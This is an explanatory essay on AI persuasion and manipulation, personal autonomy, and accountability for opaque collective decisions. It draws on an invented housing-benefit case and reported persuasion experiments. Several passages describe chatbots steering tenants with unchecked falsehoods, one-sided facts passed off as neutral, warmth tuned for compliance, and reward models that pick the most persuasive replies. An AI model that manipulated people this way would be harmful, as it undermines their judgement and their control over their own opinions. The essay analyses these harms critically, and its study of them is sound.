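# AI persuasion, personal autonomy and accountability for opaque collective decisions

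## Two ways people can lose control of decisions

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, above all chatbots, to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Its potential audience is already large. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some about politics, and campaigns reportedly use AI to trade text messages with voters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

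A collective decision combines the contributions of several people, organisations or AI systems. Councils, companies and ministries make such decisions daily, and software now does some of the sorting, summarising and forecasting behind them. A decision process is opaque when the people it affects, or the people running it, cannot find out why it produced its result.

Both subjects concern control over decisions, but either problem can occur without the other. A tenant may form her own opinion carefully and never learn how her council reached its decision. Even if the council publishes every step of its reasoning, someone else may have planted the opinions it adds up.

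### An invented case: the housing benefit

In this invented example, a city pays low-income tenants a benefit worth 60% of their rent. Its finance department proposes a flat £400 a month instead, and the council asks residents for their views.

Amina, a tenant who pays £900, asks a chatbot what the change would mean. The reply is polite and, as far as she can tell, accurate. It opens by arguing that percentage benefits push rents up, gives several supporting figures, and mentions towards the end that tenants in expensive districts would lose money. Amina opposed the change before the conversation but mildly favours it by the end. She asks the chatbot to draft her submission and sends it. Several thousand other residents ask the same chatbot much the same question.

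The council's software then sorts 6,000 submissions into fourteen themes and counts the submissions in each. Fairness between tenants ranks first and fear of losing one's home ranks ninth. A forecasting model estimates that keeping the present benefit would cost an extra £31 million over five years. A committee of nine receives a four-page paper with both results, then votes five to four for the flat payment.

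The chatbot may have changed Amina's mind with a good argument that was new to her. Or the order and sheer number of its points may have swayed her, and she would have kept her original view if the reply had begun with her own £140 monthly loss. She cannot easily tell which, because she never saw that other reply. The chatbot could have steered her either because someone instructed it to favour the flat payment or because its training accidentally gave it that slant. Whether any of this counts as manipulation is a separate question, and different accounts tie manipulation to deception, bypassed judgement or exploited weakness.

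Suppose Amina now works out what she will lose and asks why the committee made its decision. The chair refers her to the four-page paper. The official who wrote the paper can show her the counts, but the software proposed the themes and a colleague who has since left approved them. The company that supplied the forecast can list its data and assumptions, but it would have to run the model many more times to say which of them accounts for the £31 million, and nobody has paid for that. The five members who voted in favour had different reasons, and two of them would have voted the other way on a lower forecast. Everyone has answered Amina honestly, but she still does not know why she is losing £140 a month.

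Each problem also makes the other worse. The theme count treats each of the thousands of submissions as a separate judgement. If one chatbot supplied the same considerations to most of the people who wrote in, the count partly measures the chatbot's influence, and readers could not tell this from the table of themes.

Newspapers and canvassers have always tried to persuade residents, and committees have always voted on reports that few members could check. The effects of AI should be judged against these existing practices. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion on society depends on what it displaces. The difference now is that a single system can hold a separate conversation with every resident at once, and software can process what the public writes to officials, who used to read it themselves.

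The last part of that story has a real counterpart in Britain. The Incubator for AI, a team of software developers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. The government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response.

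The Incubator tested this on a consultation about reform of health and disability benefits. When one person checked each response, that person left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, and the median check took 19 seconds. When two people checked the same responses, they agreed exactly on 65%. On average, the reviewers' corrections moved a common theme by half a place in the ranking. These are the developer's own results, and the reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked, which may have made agreement easier. Still, the results are fair evidence that the tool sorts responses about as consistently as people do. They do not measure how much weight a minister gives to each theme. In July 2026 a government notice, *Consult* (2026), invited departments to join a waiting list, with a full rollout across government planned for 2027.

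### What a language model is, and how it acquires a goal

The chatbot in the example runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers adjust its many internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts enormous quantities of existing text well. To reply, the program picks a probable next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train it further on sample conversations so that it answers questions.

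Nothing in that procedure is designed to change anyone's mind about housing benefit. Developers and operators can add that goal, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing so.

The easiest method is to place an instruction, or prompt, ahead of the conversation. The simplest prompt in the experiments was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others named a technique, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence. Users of an ordinary chatbot usually do not see this text. A landlords' association could put a chatbot on its website and instruct it to defend the flat payment, and a tenant would see only the replies.

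A more laborious method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further. The researchers collected about 9,000 conversations that had strongly shifted people's opinions and adjusted the weights of some models to make their replies more like those conversations.

They also trained a second model, called a reward model, on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot generated 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the person received the one with the highest predicted effect. The "goal" here is a selection rule, so the machine doesn't need to want anything, and the chatbot that writes the candidates need not have changed.

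### How a persuasion experiment works

To test whether a conversation changes people's minds, experimenters randomly assign who talks to whom. Asking people afterwards is not enough, because those who choose to discuss housing policy with a chatbot may already have been wavering.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual design. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, measured as the average of three questions. A computer then randomly assigned them to talk with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statement again.

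Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation they have. The control group shows how much ratings drift anyway, because people answer the same question twice or simply enjoy a chat. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups at the end:

*effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the control conversation*

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group finishes at 57 and the control group at 52. The persuaded group moved by 7 points, but the effect is 5 because the control group also moved by 2. In practice researchers also adjust for each person's starting rating, which removes a lot of noise. That is one reason to ask the question beforehand, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that political scientists have recently recommended measuring both before and after.

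Any such estimate would differ a little with other participants, so researchers report a confidence interval around it. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary online workers trying to persuade strangers had an effect of 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 6.1. The interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect. The whole interval lies above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. But the interval describes the average, and some people may have moved much further or in the opposite direction. It also accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by a badly worded question or an unusual set of volunteers.

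Dropout is another source of error, because the groups may no longer be comparable if more people leave one than the other. In the first of the 2026 studies, 5% of matched participants dropped out before the final rating, and the rate differed between conditions. The researchers recalculated their main comparisons under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and the direction of the results did not change.

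### What five points would mean for a vote

A 5-point effect means that people who met the persuader ended, on average, 5 points closer to the advocated position than the control group did. It does not mean that 5% of them changed sides, because that share depends on their positions beforehand.

Suppose every resident of a town moves 5 points towards the flat payment, and anyone at 50 or above counts as a supporter. If opinions are spread evenly between 25 and 75 at the start, one resident in ten becomes a supporter. If half the town starts at 10 and the other half at 90, nobody does. If everyone starts at 47, the whole town does. An average shift of 5 points can also come from one resident in ten moving 50 points while the others don't move at all.

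The number of people reached matters as much. If only one resident in twenty ever has such a conversation, the city's average moves by a quarter of a point.

A voter persuaded to support the flat payment may still choose a candidate because of schools or party loyalty, or not vote at all, so careful studies measure voting separately from opinions on policy. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* asked people how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who held the view they had just heard defended. The supplement to Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, covers voting likelihood and vote choice under a separate heading. These measures are still survey answers, and participants in the second study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. Hackenburg and colleagues did not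 test vote choice, and they cite earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

A 5-point shift in attitude can still matter. In a close contest, a small shift among the right people can decide the outcome, and Amina's committee split five to four. But attitude points don't convert into votes at a fixed rate, and a claim that moves from one to the other without explaining how deserves suspicion.

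### Where the worry came from

Burtell and Woodside (2023) set out much of the present concern in *Artificial Influence*, before anyone had run experiments on this scale. They argued that an AI system does not tire, has no reputation to protect, and can produce many candidate replies and send whichever seems most persuasive. Researchers have since built and tested something very close to this, the reward model of 2025. Such systems could also talk to millions of people individually, which, they argued, would shift persuasive power towards whoever had the money, data and expertise to run them.

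The rest of the argument is more speculative. If machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might become closely correlated with the machines' output. Those beliefs would then depend on the few people who administer the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives reward, such as customers who are easier to predict. Burtell and Woodside concluded that power could shift towards "opaque systems we do not fully understand and cannot fully control". That phrase covers both concerns in the housing case, that opinion is steered and that the reasons for a decision can no longer be traced.

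Their evidence consisted of individual cases. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had become convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never intended it to convince him of anything. Cicero, a program by Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, had won an online tournament against 21 people who did not know they were facing a machine. Such cases show that AI can persuade people, but not how often or how strongly. The paper also gave reasons for doubt, including that AI has no body or first-hand experience and that people often distrust new technology. Concluding that people's beliefs would become correlated also requires assuming that most people listen to a few similar systems and that rival persuaders do not cancel each other out.

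In October of the same year Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave the worry its best-known wording. He wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman predicted the order of these developments but gave no dates. A machine might surpass people at changing minds while still falling short of them at most mental work, much as chess programs beat grandmasters but could do nothing else. Altman did not specify which humans the machine would surpass, in what medium, or at changing what, so nobody can say whether the forecast has come true.

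Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a less obvious danger. He imagined the whole world talking to one model that "just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," said Altman. They could both be right, because a chatbot might convert almost nobody and still move several thousand tenants a few points in the same direction, with each tenant sure that the opinion in her submission was her own.

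## Persuasion, manipulation and nudging told apart

Whether the chatbot manipulated Amina depends partly on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. They agree more about rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons and evidence that she can examine and reject, and coercion means leaving her no acceptable choice but to comply. Manipulation is neither of these, but many other influences aren't either. A canteen that puts its fruit in front of its cakes, for example, hasn't argued with its customers or threatened them, and few of them would say that it had manipulated them.

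### Persuasion and coercion

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe two ways to influence a person's decision: changing her options or changing how she understands them. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so late shifts bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay, which changes the team's options. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion because the staff can see what she is doing and can still say no.

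She could also threaten to sack anyone who goes home early. This is coercion if it leaves the staff with no acceptable alternative, so the same threat may coerce a salesman with no other prospects but only annoy a colleague who has two job offers.

Coercion doesn't impair a person's judgement. She has to understand the threat for it to work, and afterwards she can explain exactly why she gave in. People who have been manipulated often can't explain why they acted as they did, and Susser and colleagues say they feel played, whereas coerced people feel used.

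This suggests a rough test for separating manipulation from rational persuasion, which is whether the influence still works after the person is told how it works. The manager's point about light evenings would still persuade after a full explanation, but a false claim that head office is about to cut the team would not. The test is only rough because a guilt trip may succeed even when its target knows how it works.

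### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups.

One group of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without going through their deliberation. The clearest example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink, though real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work that way. Taken literally, this definition covers very little. It excludes exaggerating the benefits of a plan, because the listener still deliberates, but with misleading information. If "bypassing" instead means any influence that isn't rational, the definition covers too much. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to create an impression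 that one day's clothes hardly justify, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

Some philosophers have revised the idea that manipulation bypasses deliberation, saying that it damages deliberation instead. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators need victims who can reason, because they exploit that ability to make the victims respond badly to the reasons they have. This account fits a confidence trick much better than "bypassing" does. But it leaves open which reasons matter, since what is prudent for someone may differ from what she values or what morality requires.

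On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state in someone, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to a minor point. Iago does all three to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. A teenager who nags for a new phone is a counterexample. The parent believes nothing false and knows exactly what the teenager wants, but buys the phone to make the nagging stop.

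Supporters of this account also disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the belief or reason as faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty. The difference hardly matters with Iago, who meets both conditions, but it matters a great deal with a machine, which may not regard any belief or reason as faulty.

The pressure account easily covers the teenager's case, because it treats manipulation as making refusal worse for someone without coercing them. In a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Pure misdirection is a counterexample to the account, because it can steer people without putting any pressure on them. Most of the philosophers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that pressure can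 be manipulative.

An obvious solution is to join the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. Noggle's answer, from 2025, is that both lead people into mistakes. A trick produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, doubts that any definition will work and thinks influences just resemble the clear cases more or less closely. To judge a chatbot, it may be enough to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is really objectionable.

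### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On their account, influence that appeals to conscious decision-making is not manipulation, even if the resulting decision is irrational.

Susser and colleagues use a martini example to argue that trickery is the wrong test for manipulation. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends, who don't want to drink alone, put the finest martinis in front of you. On Noggle's earlier account, they are manipulating you because they are creating a desire for something you have reason to avoid. Susser and colleagues disagree, because you can see that your friends are tempting you and the decision remains yours.

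In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three writers add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. One of their cases shows that a visible message can still be a hidden influence. Uber's app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 away from earning $330. The drivers could read the message, but the figure was arbitrary and meant to exploit people's preoccupation with goals.

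Open peer pressure is the standard counterexample to the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Teenagers who urge a friend to smoke don't hide what they are doing or why, yet most people would call this manipulative. Defenders of the account could reply that it is bullying, or some other wrong that deserves its own name. That reply is consistent, but it keeps the definition by departing from ordinary usage.

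### Nudges and hypernudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made "nudge" a technical term in their 2008 book of that name. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) quotes their definition of a nudge as any feature of the way a choice is laid out that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Putting the fruit in front of the cake is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a savings plan that they can leave by ticking a box. The dealership's overtime pay is not a nudge, because it changes what the staff earn.

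A nudge differs from rational persuasion in that it doesn't require an argument, and from coercion in that every option stays open and easy to choose. An influence can be both a nudge and manipulative, because nudges are defined by the options they leave people and manipulation by how it works. Susser and colleagues hold that some nudges are manipulative.

Yeung coined "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises and keeps adjusting. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. The hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances too. (It is also a doubtful nudge, since ignoring it may damage the car.) Google Maps only suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, calculates a new one from the car's current position and live traffic data.

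Such a system uses data in three ways. It adjusts what a person sees next based on her own behaviour, sends data back to its designer, who can reuse them elsewhere, and adjusts the choices offered to everyone based on trends across the whole population. One change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time. Google Maps is a fairly gentle example, since the driver picks the destination. Yeung worries more about companies that use the same techniques to steer people towards the company's goals.

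Critics object even to helpful nudges. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own ..." (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). Their complaint concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her choices by her own reasons, more than freedom in the narrow sense. They find something paternalistic in policies that take advantage of people's "psychological foibles", even for those people's own good (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). The reasoning behind such objections, as set out in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, is that we treat people as self-governing by giving them reasons, whereas nudges work through mental shortcuts and so bypass the capacity we ought to respect.

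The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a nudge can be wrong even if some nudging is unavoidable. Defenders of nudging usually point out that a canteen has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. In the Encyclopedia's example, passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

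In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy rejects the premise, shared by both sides, that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge gives reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. For instance, if an employer enrols everyone in a particular savings plan, an employee may sensibly take this as a sign that the plan is decent. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge is the real threat to autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from people.

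His argument depends heavily on the words "well designed". The employee's shortcut is sensible only if the employer picked the plan for the employees' benefit. If a fund manager paid for the position, the same shortcut misleads her, even though she reasons no worse than before. Parmer (2023) similarly concludes, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, that people can reason well under a nudge, but designers can rely on that reasoning to lead them to the designers' own ends. So Hausman and Welch are probably wrong if they mean that every nudge avoids reasoning, and right that a nudge can take control away from someone. Whether a nudge does so depends on whether the feature that influenced the person's choice was a good reason for it.

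### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, apply these distinctions to chatbots in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call output manipulative if it is likely to do this by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.

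They then separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is damage to the person's decision-making itself, whatever happens next. If a chatbot used sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and she went on to develop an eating disorder, that would be outcome harm without process harm. A chatbot that used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting would do process harm even if he ended up healthier.

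On this view, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does. El-Sayed and colleagues add that persuasion is only rational if the listener can follow the argument. Giving her reasons in technical language she cannot understand is manipulation masked as rational persuasion.

The distinction is useful to developers because they can check text for invented evidence or threats without knowing who will read it. Companies mostly regulate outcomes instead, for example by blocking text that encourages self-harm, but many outcomes depend on the reader. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

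El-Sayed and colleagues also say there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation, but that claim is too strong. Cohen, who uses the word "manipulation" very broadly, argues that it is not even typically bad, since small manipulations help much of social life go smoothly. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that persuasion and manipulation are also hard to tell apart in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames a client about his body to make the same point.

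### Four cases from the housing dispute

Four invented cases show where these definitions differ. In the first, a landlords' association runs a chatbot that gives Amina forty facts in ten minutes, all true and all favouring the flat payment. In the second, the chatbot tells her that rents fell by 8% in a neighbouring city after a similar change. They actually rose, and neither the software nor anyone at the association checked. In the third, the city's benefit form has a pre-ticked box that enrols eligible tenants in a hardship supplement. Tenants gain from the supplement and can untick the box in a second. In the fourth, the chatbot writes warmly because the association's tests showed that more tenants then agreed to sign its petition.

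| | Forty true facts | Unchecked falsehood | Helpful default | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Each fact is, but the selection may not be | No | Only if the default itself gives a reason | No |
| Coercion | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason | Only if the pace prevents thought | No | Yes, if the tenant never notices the box | Only in the loose sense |
| Trickery | Yes, if the list passes for a balanced one | Yes, unless the trickster must know better | No | Yes, if it suggests concern that nobody feels |
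| Pressure | Only if she agrees in order to end it | No | No | Slightly, if refusing feels rude |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she can't easily tell it is one-sided | Yes, if she can't easily find out | Only if the box is easy to miss | Yes, if its purpose is hidden |
| Nudge | No | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Hypernudge | No | No | No, because everyone gets the same box | Only if it adapts to her replies |
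| Process harm | Some | High | Some | Some |

Forty facts in ten minutes gives Amina fifteen seconds for each. She could examine and reject any one of them, but not all, and she cannot examine the facts that the chatbot left out. A barrister also argues one side, but the court knows which side that is, and another barrister replies. If the chatbot announced that it was making the landlords' case and gave her time to check it, this would be ordinary advocacy. If it presented the list as neutral information, this would be manipulation on both the trickery and the hidden-influence accounts.

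The claim about rents does not count as rational persuasion, whatever anyone intended, because an unchecked falsehood is not trustworthy evidence. But it does not bypass Amina's reasoning, since she may reason flawlessly from the false figure to the wrong conclusion. This is a serious problem for the view that manipulation essentially bypasses reason.

The ticked box is plainly a nudge. A good outcome does not show that the process was sound, since a tenant who never saw the box made no decision about the supplement. But the city could print "We have ticked this because eligible tenants gain from it" beside the box, and the default would lose little of its effect, which suggests that it works much as Levy describes. If the ticked box instead passed tenants' phone numbers to a lender, the design would be identical but the printed sentence would be false.

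This also shows that El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking of mechanisms by risk of harm is too coarse for judging particular cases. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as threats and fearmongering, come at the top and personalisation at the bottom. Defaults and cherry-picked facts both fall in the middle, under changes to the choice environment, so the helpful box and the forty one-sided facts get the same rating, although the facts are far more worrying. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is not an exact science and use it only to decide which problems to tackle first.

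The warm tone is the hardest of the four to classify. People often act friendly to get their way, and this is often no worse than dressing up for an interview. El-Sayed and colleagues see an inherent risk in a chatbot's friendliness because, in their view, AI systems have no feelings behind it. The stronger objection is that the association kept the tone because it raised the number of signatures, not because it made the petition easier to understand, while a tenant would naturally take it as concern for her. The tone is therefore manipulative on the trickery and hidden-influence accounts, though mildly so if she can still read the petition and decline to sign.

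### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

In three of these cases somebody meant to influence the tenants, and in the case of the false rent figure the association at least meant to win them over. Cases where nobody chose the method are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software that tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever produces more purchases, votes or time online. The software may settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them. The reward model of 2025 selects replies in much the same way, whether they persuade through evidence or flattery.

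One answer is that software without intentions cannot manipulate anyone. On Claudia Mills's account, for example, manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. If software has no opinion about which reasons are good, it cannot do this. Some philosophers who want to keep the link with intention speak instead of "manipulation-like" influence, or of manipulation in a looser sense. Keeping that link has the advantage of directing blame at people, who can answer for what they did.

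The opposite answer begins with people, who seem able to manipulate without fully meaning to. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives lavish presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though she never consciously intends that. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something, and being reckless about how one gets them to do it, is enough for manipulation. Michael Klenk goes further and defines manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method shows them any reason to do what the influencer wants. A program that selects replies purely for their effect seems to fit this definition. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question of intention by defining manipulative output by its likely effects on people.

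One objection to Klenk's definition is that it also covers a faulty road sign, which works without regard for drivers' reasons but which nobody would call manipulative. A defender can reply that developers built the reply-picking program to change people's minds, and that it will keep using a bad reason for as long as that reason works. This is a good reply, but it makes the definition depend on the developers' purpose again.

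Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear why the question is being asked. A company deciding whether to block a reply only needs to know how the reply is likely to affect a reader's judgement. Blaming someone requires finding a person who intended the influence or was careless about it. Developers who reward software for changing minds, and never look at how it does so, closely resemble Baron's reckless manipulator.

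In Amina's case, if the landlords' association had told the chatbot to favour the flat payment while posing as neutral, the association would have used the chatbot to manipulate her. If the slant was an accident of training and nobody was trying to change her mind, the word "manipulation" fits poorly, though she would have lost just as much control over her opinion.

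## What makes a belief or choice a person's own

Even if nobody manipulated Amina, the opinion in her submission may not be her own. Everything she thinks has causes outside her, including her parents, her schooling and her rent, so a chatbot's influence alone doesn't settle whether the opinion is hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, every account of autonomy tries to separate influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but they disagree about why, so a chatbot may undermine it on one account and not on another.

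### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in wanting to have, or not to have, certain desires. He calls these wants second-order desires in his essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, he calls this a second-order volition. On his account, her will is free if she can have the will she wants.

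Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts. The first hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. The craving is his own, but he sides with his desire to stop, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan cleverly how to get the drug but never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would revive the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug even if he wanted to stop, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely.

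Gerald Dworkin based his account of autonomy on a similar idea. In his early version, a person is autonomous if she identifies with her desires and nobody has corrupted the reflection that led her to identify with them. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he dropped the identification requirement and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He allowed that an autonomous person might choose to live under someone else's orders.

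To undermine a person's autonomy on Frankfurt's account, an AI system would have to move her to act on a desire she wishes she didn't have. A companion app would do this if it kept a man chatting until three in the morning when he wanted to be someone who goes to bed. Ordinary persuasion would not do this, so if Amina now favours the flat payment and is happy to favour it, her choice is still autonomous on Frankfurt's account. On Dworkin's later account, the chatbot would have to weaken her capacity to reconsider. It might do that without changing any particular opinion, for example by answering so quickly and so often that she loses the habit of reconsidering.

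Watson objects that second-order desires are simply more desires, so it is unclear why they should be more the person's own than her other desires. Frankfurt answers that someone can commit herself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises. Watson also points out that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to enjoy their lot, might well have the will they want. The philosopher Taylor Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because it is based only on how a person's desires fit together when she acts. Any influence that changes all of those desires together is a problem for such an account.

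### How a desire was acquired

John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looks at the past instead. He starts from the fact that no one is self-made and asks what kind of history is compatible with self-government. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which come to this:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
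- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

These conditions concern how Amina came to her new opinion, so whether she likes that opinion does not determine whether she is autonomous. Suppose someone had shown her during the conversation that she was being persuaded mostly by the order of the points. Her new opinion fails the test if she would have objected, and passes if she would not have minded. The same conversation could therefore make her less autonomous without affecting her neighbour's autonomy. It is hard to find out how she would have reacted, because the conversation has already changed her by the time a researcher explains the method.

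Christman developed the test for preferences and left open whether it also works for beliefs. He uses "preference" to mean any favourable attitude towards a state of affairs. That includes Amina's support for the flat payment, but perhaps not her belief that percentage benefits push up rents.

Mele noticed a gap in Christman's rationality condition, which applies only to reflection on how a desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present too. The gap matters for someone who sensibly decided years ago to rely on a chatbot but can no longer think clearly about whether to continue.

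### Responding to reasons

The accounts so far place no limit on what an autonomous person may want or believe. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) instead centres autonomy on responding to genuine reasons and values. A simple test is whether the person would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. A driver who turns back because the bridge is closed, but would have driven on if it had been open, is responding to a reason.

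On this account, a belief is not a person's own if an AI system has made it insensitive to the facts that bear on it. The landlords' chatbot, which gave Amina forty true facts in favor of the flat payment, would have found forty even if the evidence as a whole had pointed the other way. If she would have agreed in either case, her belief depends more on the landlords' interests than on the policy's merits. This is so even though she is happy with her view and would not have stopped the conversation.

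The word "genuine" is problematic. A man who gives up a good career to count lighthouses may be making a mistake, but he seems to be governing himself if he has thought it through. Christman therefore objects to requiring that a person's desires be objectively rational, because this separates autonomy from what people actually decide. The requirement is easier to defend for beliefs about rents, which can be factually right or wrong, than for views about how a city should treat its tenants.

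### Freedom from another's power

Philip Pettit's theory in *Republicanism* (1997) is about freedom more than autonomy, but it covers a danger that the other accounts miss. On his view, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will and she has no control over how he uses that power. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives an order, the slave can live as he likes only because the master permits it.

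An AI system could therefore violate this kind of freedom without changing anyone's mind. It would do so if a company had the power to alter what its chatbot tells millions of people about housing, and those people could not detect the change, challenge it or easily go elsewhere. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, but not honest advice. A chatbot that openly argues for the landlords may leave people freer than a strictly neutral one that nobody can hold to account, provided tenants can check its claims and consult others.

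In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett also treats the social side of freedom as central. He argues that we cannot understand what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination without a form of freedom he calls social autonomy.

### An adviser who is always right

Suppose Tomas has an adviser, perhaps a machine, that is right about everything, including what he will be glad of in ten years. He always does what it recommends, even when choosing which job to take or whom to marry. He prospers and regrets nothing.

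In a footnote, Frankfurt describes a case close to Tomas's, in which a man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves that person, without knowing what it is. If Tomas wants to obey, he has the will he wants. Christman, who argues that people can autonomously want their choices to be formed by very unconventional means, would also accept the arrangement if Tomas chose it clear-headedly. Kant is less accommodating and calls for people to use their own understanding "without direction from another", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

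Tomas always does what the reasons favour, but only because the adviser recommends it. He would obey even if the adviser got the next question wrong, so he isn't responding to the reasons directly. If he had checked the adviser's record and would stop listening after a few bad mistakes, he would be responding to reasons indirectly, as a sensible patient does with a doctor. If he would never stop, he has given up responding to reasons even indirectly. Pettit would ask who can reprogram the adviser and whether Tomas can dismiss it.

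Tomas may still be better off, but that wouldn't show that he has kept his autonomy. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* lists arguments that a supporter of such advisers might make, including that people are chronically short-sighted and care more about one identifiable victim than about many statistical ones. If that is right, it may be a reason to give up some autonomy for better results. People do sometimes want to make this trade. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* reports that advisees facing difficult decisions preferred paternalism to full autonomy, and that doctors did not expect this. But wanting guidance on a frightening operation doesn't mean wanting it on every decision.

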